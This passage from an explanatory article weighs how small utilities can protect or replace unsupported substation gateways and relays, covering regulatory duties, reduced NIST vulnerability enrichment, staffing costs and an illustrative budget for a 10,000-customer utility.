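| Low-impact US substation | Basic access controls and incident planning |
| US federal civilian agency | Replacement by about February 2027 if it counts as an edge device, and faster action if the flaw is in the most dangerous group |
| EU utility, gateway bought in 2012 | No support duty for the manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, but a duty to report if it learns of an attack |

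Outside the federal agency, these rules don't force anyone to replace the gateway soon. The operator has to decide what to do.

A utility first has to discover that it owns an affected gateway. This has become harder since April 2026. NIST used to add severity scores and product lists to most public vulnerability records, but according to Nozomi Networks, it now does so only for flaws that attackers are known to have used, software used by the federal government and certain critical software. Industry estimates put these groups at 15 to 20 percent of new records. A utility that relies on automatic matching might never receive an alert about its gateway.

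Once the operator knows about the vulnerability, it can block the contractor's remote access the same day and allow connections only from the control centre. It should also look for signs that somebody got in earlier. If a suitable filter is available, the operator might install it within two weeks, and meanwhile check that crews can open and close the breakers by hand.

Disconnecting the gateway completely is safer against outside attack but removes remote control of the substation. If the utility then had to keep one person there day and night at $60 an hour, it would cost $1,440 a day, or about $259,000 over six months. If a replacement gateway cost $25,000 installed, staffing would cost more than that within 18 days. Disconnection therefore makes sense for a short emergency, while the blocks and filter are cheaper protection until the utility can replace the gateway.

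The NCSC reached a similar conclusion in May 2026, when it warned of a wave of patches for flaws found by AI. It said organisations will need to replace unsupported technology or bring it back into support, especially where outsiders can reach it, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*.

### What a small utility can afford

Most small utilities can't afford to replace everything. The table gives invented but plausible costs for a utility with 10,000 customers, ten substations and 100 old relays. The relay figure includes engineering, testing and installation, which can easily cost more than the relay itself.

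| Measure | Assumed cost | Total | Per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take sites off the internet | $1,500 per substation | $15,000 | $1.50 |
| Practise manual operation | $2,000 per substation each year | $20,000 a year | $2 a year |
| Filter outside traffic | $15,000 per substation | $150,000 | $15 |
| Divide the network | $20,000 per substation | $200,000 | $20 |
| Replace all relays | $40,000 per relay | $4 million | $400 |

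At these prices, the utility could take every site off the internet for less than the cost of replacing one relay. The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation's average of $20,000 per utility would cover that work, but only 0.5 percent of the cost of replacing all the relays. Replacing them over 20 years would cost $20 per customer a year before interest, which is more manageable, but would leave some relays in place until the late 2040s.

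The totals leave out the staff who maintain filters, review alerts and keep the device list current. A utility with one IT employee may struggle to do this work even if someone else buys the equipment. Free assessments from CISA could help, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that layoffs, retirements and forced relocations have affected the regional offices that carry them out. CISA has permission to hire 329 people for critical vacancies across the agency.

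The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, wants more help from vendors and from the people who find flaws in their products. One of its officials, quoted by S&P Global, said in July that patches and other protections need to arrive as quickly as AI finds vulnerabilities. This demand is reasonable because small utilities can't write firmware updates, but even if patches came faster, utilities would still have to pay for the outages and technicians needed to install them.

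Replacement orders could add to the cost. A 2026 executive order restricts foreign-produced equipment for the high-voltage grid and does not automatically exempt installed equipment, according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI*. In September the Department of Energy was still asking how to apply it. If the department ordered replacements based on where equipment was made, a small utility might have to postpone replacing an unsupported gateway that attackers could reach more easily. Regulators could reduce this risk by letting utilities replace the most exposed and consequential devices first.
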